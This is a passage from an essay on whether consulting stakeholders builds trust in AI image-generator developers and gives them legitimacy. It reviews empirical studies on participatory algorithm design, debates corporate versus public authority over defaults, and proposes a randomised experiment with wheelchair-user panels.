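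The researchers asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design the system for allocating donations. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in details such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices. Participants who continued could write their own scoring rules, then choose whether the rules or the trained model represented them better. For each donation, the 23 resulting models ranked the possible recipients, and Borda's rule combined the rankings.

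Participants also said how much each group's votes should count, giving staff 46% on average, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff models and eight recipient models, each staff member had about five times as many votes as each recipient. Participants favoured staff because they thought staff understood the whole operation best, and even the donors put themselves last. The same weights would have looked rigged if the charity had imposed them.

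In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of different groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. Some became more sympathetic once they saw how hard the choices were. But the openness also let one volunteer see that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had built it together, but she trusted the charity less than before.

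The algorithm also spread donations more evenly than the staff had when the researchers tested it on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the staff's actual decisions. The median distance from donor to recipient was 5.5 miles with the algorithm, down from 6.15.

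The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on distribution. *WeBuildAI* had no control group, and the researchers who asked about trust had built the system. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Eight participants dropped out after the first session or two, and only 15 completed all the individual sessions. The people who ate the food took no part because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

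*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences related to policy questions, and an interactive display showed predicted support for each policy alongside people's accounts. Every participant then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display increased trust, understanding of other people's views and the perceived legitimacy of the decisions.

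This suggests that hearing other people's reasons helps the losing side accept a result. A developer could easily show voters each other's reasons when they vote on image defaults. Someone who wanted the generator's pictures of nurses to match local statistics might accept a more varied default after hearing from a male nurse whose patients keep mistaking him for a doctor. But the effect doesn't depend on the decision being right, so a company could also use moving stories to make people trust a bad rule more than they should.

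Participation may also improve some parts of trust and not others. *From Participation to Trust?* (Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller, 2025) reports a 725-person online experiment, unrelated to AI, that varied how much people took part in designing a science article. Active participation made the scientist seem kinder and more honest, but no more expert, and it didn't make the article more credible. If the same is true of image generators, wheelchair users who attend a workshop may come to believe that the developer means well without expecting its model to draw a usable ramp.

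### People who only hear about it

The wider public doesn't get to speak or meet the researchers, so a developer has to rely on people hearing about the process, believing the account and caring about it. The evidence on how they respond comes from surveys that describe a process to people who had no part in it.

In a survey experiment with 2,083 adults on local government in South Korea, Kim found that respondents considered decisions more legitimate when the process included public participation. The effect was stronger among people with anti-elite attitudes, which may encourage AI companies because their critics often distrust powerful institutions. But a local council already has a recognised right to make local decisions, so participation adds to existing legitimacy, which a software company may lack.

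People value participation less when they have to give up something else for it. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports an older pair of German studies in which more than 3,000 people chose between public-sector algorithms that predicted either burglaries or skin cancer. Each person made ten choices between designs that differed in features such as stakeholder involvement (input legitimacy), transparency (throughput legitimacy) and effectiveness (output legitimacy), which meant the share of real cases the algorithm caught. People were willing to give up both involvement and transparency for small gains in effectiveness.

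The Korean and German results are compatible, because Kim's respondents could have participation without giving anything up, while the German respondents had to accept missed burglaries and cancers in exchange for it. An image generator involves a different trade, because a picture that is better for one user can misrepresent someone else. A user who cares only about realistic hands might willingly give up wheelchair users' role in setting the rules, since wheelchair users would bear the loss. The German studies did not test this kind of trade.

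Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, came closer to varying who sets an AI company's rules. They described imaginary companies using five attributes with three levels each, which gives 243 possible companies. Each respondent rated 40 of them, and the researchers discarded the first 13 as practice.

One attribute varied whether the company's standards came from its own internal rules, national industry standards or international ones. External standards increased trust. Transparency and benevolence had the largest effects, while data quality and reliability mattered less. The benevolence attribute had three versions: a company that foresees its technology's benefits for society and uses customer feedback, one that foresees them but ignores feedback, and one that does neither.

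The overall effect of benevolence combines the effects of listening to customers and thinking about society, so its size doesn't show how much listening adds. Customers are also a narrower group than stakeholders. More seriously, respondents had no reason to doubt the descriptions, whereas in real life the company writes the description and readers may suspect participation-washing. Prissé and colleagues measured how people respond to a claim they have no way to check.

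Larger surveys have measured public preferences about who should govern AI in general. In a choice experiment in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) found that people generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation, and international approaches to national ones. Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman (*Lending legitimacy to corporate digital responsibility*) found that the more customers worried about AI, the more strongly they preferred government regulation to self-regulation by firms.

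Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). "None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of those who chose an arrangement wanted a multinational or public-private partnership. Respondents who thought monitoring more important were less likely to choose private firms.

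These surveys show that a company that sets rules alone starts at a disadvantage, but not how much a consultation would reduce it. They also concern powerful AI in general, and someone who wants an international body to oversee dangerous systems may be content to let OpenAI decide how an image generator lights a wedding picture.

How a company runs its consultation could matter too. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. Automated interviews and summaries make it cheaper to consult many people but may deter some of the people a developer wants to reach. Fulay's results don't contradict this, because they show how the display affected people who had already agreed to take part.

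### Image generators

A direct test would measure people's trust in an image generator, let stakeholders change its objectives, and then measure trust again. It isn't clear that anyone has done this. In Montreal, the LIVS team used residents' judgments to tune a generator, but the evaluation Mushkani reports measured which pictures people preferred. A resident could prefer the tuned model's pictures and still distrust whoever planned to use them to redesign her street.

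*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a half-day workshop where 14 residents used an image generator to discuss public spaces. They used Stable Diffusion XL, without any retraining, to picture their ideas for parks, streets and squares, and could mark their favourites with a heart. The residents did not design the generator, despite what the title might suggest.

The pictures gave people ideas and helped them explain their own. Participants also found that the generator handled reduced mobility, local architecture and bilingual prompts poorly, and that many pictures looked polished but could have shown a square in any city. These findings are about using a generator as a consultation tool. Participants didn't set the generator's objectives, so the findings can't show how doing so would affect trust.

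The workshop points to a risk that a polished picture can make a proposal look settled. A resident who has seen her ideal square on a screen may be angrier if the city builds something else. The organisers told participants that the pictures were conceptual and not binding. A developer that consults people about defaults should be just as clear about which suggestions it has promised to carry out.

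### Can a company gain authority by asking?

Even if consultation made everyone trust a developer, the developer could still lack the right to decide. On a strict view, only elected bodies can confer that right. Engel describes a version of this view from German constitutional law, in which public power must come from the people through elections and legislation. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated power, but this needs an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. By this standard, a company doesn't gain a mandate by consulting a thousand people, because the people it didn't invite haven't authorised anyone to speak for them.

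On one view, a developer may decide what its image generator produces, within the law, without consulting anybody, because the generator doesn't tax or imprison anyone. Newspaper editors also choose photographs without a public mandate, and a free press depends on that freedom.

The comparison works for many choices about style, but less well for how a group appears by default, because a dominant generator can influence the pictures in newspapers, textbooks and advertisements at the same time. A company has the right to make choices about a product it owns, but that right doesn't give wheelchair users a reason to accept the company's view of what a wheelchair user looks like.

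If a disability organisation's members vote on a standard and the developer commits to applying it, a member who dislikes one of the resulting defaults has some reason to accept it, because her own organisation settled the question through a procedure she could take part in. The standard's authority covers only those members and that subject, and lasts only as long as the developer keeps its promise. It doesn't extend to wheelchair users outside the organisation. Advice that the developer can freely ignore doesn't create even this much authority.

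*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that authority should come from the forum that writes the rules rather than from the firm that applies them. The public would write rules for AI through institutions that their community already recognises as authoritative. People affected by a decision would receive reasons they could understand and a credible way to have the decision reviewed. The details would vary from place to place, because a forum that one society accepts may have little authority in another.

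A practical test of the proposal is whether people know where to find the rules and whom to petition to change them. Current image generators do badly on this test. OpenAI's rule on religious satire, which few people noticed, is an example.

The proposal's weak point is that it defines legitimacy as recognition, "an audience-side judgment that power is exercised rightfully", which is perceived legitimacy. If recognition were enough, a sham consultation could make a company legitimate by fooling enough people. The requirements for public authorship, reasons and review make this less likely, but they need a separate justification, such as Gabriel and Keeling's argument about justifying an AI system to the people it affects.

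Relying on elected governments has problems too. In Ada Lovelace Institute polling of the British public, reported in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, while 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

Governments also shouldn't set every default. In the Grok case, regulators had a statutory mandate to act for women whom no company had consulted. But a parliament that dictated how often pictures of nurses should show men would be using the law to control expression, and a government could use the same power to make its officials look heroic. Elected bodies have the strongest claim to set legal limits and require companies to hear complaints, but a much weaker claim to decide what an ordinary picture shows.

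A developer can at least be honest about who makes its decisions. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of text models, regards the preferences of InstructGPT's own researchers as too narrow a basis for broader legitimacy. But those researchers admitted to deciding alone, and a company that admits this claims less authority than one that presents an advisory panel as speaking for the public. Consultation can give a company better reasons for its decisions, and sometimes the permission of a particular group. Authority over everyone else would have to come from a public body that the company can't overrule.

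### An experiment on trust

An experiment could answer much of the empirical question by separating the effects of giving input, influencing the objectives, getting good pictures, and merely hearing that others took part.

Researchers would recruit wheelchair users and ask them to use an image generator, then rate how much they trust it and whether its developer has the right to choose its defaults. They would randomly assign these people to panels of ten. Some panels would vote on a rule for pictures of wheelchair users at work, and the developer would have to adopt the result. For each voting panel, the developer would impose the same rule on two other panels, one that could comment after the rule was final and one that could not comment at all. All three panels would have the same rule and differ only in how they got it.

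Half of the panels in each group would see pictures from a generator that follows the rule well, and half from one that often gets it wrong. This would let researchers separate the effect of the process from the effect of the pictures without lying to anyone about the vote.

Each person in a larger sample of the general public would read a true account of one of these processes, or no account, and see pictures from one of the two generators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people per group. For a fairly small effect of 0.2, that is 392 people per account, or about 1,600 in total. They would need about 6,300 to detect a difference of the same size between an account's effect with the good generator and its effect with the bad one.

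Detecting an effect of 0.4 among the wheelchair users would require 98 people per group, or about 300 altogether. The real number would be higher because panel members influence one another, so their answers aren't fully independent.

Researchers would need to test whether people act on their trust in the generator, as well as asking whether they trust it. They could let people choose either the generator or a photo library to illustrate a real leaflet about access at work, without seeing the result first. To measure perceived legitimacy, they could ask people who lost the vote whether the developer was still entitled to apply the rule. Wheelchair users from outside the experiment would rate the pictures without knowing which process had produced the rule. Those ratings would show whether people's trust matched the quality of the pictures.

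| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Voters and late commenters both gain trust, even with the bad generator | Being heard builds trust, so trust alone can't expose a sham |
| Only voters gain trust | Influence matters more than a chance to speak |
| Trust rises with the good generator, whatever the process | People care mainly about the pictures |
| Panels gain trust, but people who read about them don't | Developers can't win over the public by consulting a few hundred people |

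The researchers should repeat the procedure over at least three rounds, with new prompts each time, to see whether late commenters become frustrated as they did in Folger's experiment. They should also publish their predictions and methods in advance, and the developer should have no power to stop the study or withhold its results.
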